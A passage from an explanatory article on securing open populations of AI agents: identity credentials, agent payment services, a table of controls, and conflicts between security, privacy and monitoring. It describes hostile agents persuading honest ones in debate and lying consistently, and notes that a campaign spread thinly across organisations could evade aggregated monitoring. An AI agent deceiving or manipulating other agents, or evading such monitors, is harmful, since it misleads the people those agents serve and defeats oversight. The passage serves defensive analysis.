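Hostile agents can also win over honest ones during a discussion. In a study that Reid and colleagues cite, one persuasive hostile agent cut the accuracy of a debating group by 10 to 40 percentage points. Agents could vote before reading each other's arguments, but they would lose the benefit of the discussion. Even a perfect Byzantine vote ensures only that honest members agree, so if the plumber tells every insurer the same lie, they will all accept it.

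### Which controls exist in 2026

Much of the technology for identifying agents already exists. Two mature standards are decentralised identifiers, which an agent's operator can control without a central registry, and verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder that others can check. Agents can also identify themselves to websites through markers such as Web Bot Auth.

No widely trusted organisation issues credentials to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by giving out free, automated security certificates. They suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to do the same for agents, but none has taken on the job. Withdrawing a credential is also hard because, without a central provider, there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might still accept it. Current systems use credentials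 that expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

Payment companies are further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. These companies have an advantage over an open forum because their customers and merchants have already signed contracts and accepted common rules.

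| Control | Who could apply it | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools, separate contexts, spending limits | Each operator | Available now |
| Rate limits, suspensions, resetting keys | The platform | In use on Moltbook, with mixed results |
| Agents linked to verified owners | Platforms, payment networks, identity issuers | In use in places; no trusted issuer across platforms |
| Signed logs across organisations | Groups of operators | Known techniques, but each group has to agree on and build its own |
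| Joint testing | Groups of operators | Environments under development |
| Reputation that resists Sybil attacks | Several platforms together | Proposed |
| Circuit breakers across platforms | Several platforms together | Proposed |
| Monitoring of a whole open population | No obvious party | Early research |

### Conflicts between security goals

Verifying agents' owners makes an open society less open. If Moltbook admitted only agents with verified owners, it would lose about 93 per cent of its registered accounts. Many of those are probably idle or fake, so the site might hardly change. A stricter check, such as requiring an official identity document from every owner, would protect better against Sybil attacks but exclude people who have no such document or don't want to show it to Meta.

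Tracing actions conflicts with privacy. A log used to trace a payment across two companies also shows who dealt with whom, and when. The companies could share only hashes of their invoices and reveal the invoices themselves in a dispute. But if an invoice follows a standard format, an outsider could compute the hash for every likely amount until one matched. Adding a long, secret random number to the invoice text before hashing it prevents this.

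Linking agents to owners creates another privacy problem. If all of a person's agents carry the same identifier, other companies can connect her medical questions with her insurance claim. An issuer could give her a different identifier on each platform, but a platform that banned her for fraud would then need the issuer's help to warn the others.

Monitoring gives power to whoever does it. An observer needs to see many agents' messages to detect a coordinated attack, and can use what it sees for other purposes. Meta, for example, has its own agent, Muse. If competitors' agents came to depend on Meta's registry, Meta could exclude them as easily as it excludes fraudsters.

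Several organisations could each monitor their own agents and share only totals, so that no one could read everything. An attacker who spread a campaign thinly enough across the organisations might then go unnoticed in every total. Reid and colleagues say such methods are at an early stage, and it is not yet clear what kind of institution would run them.
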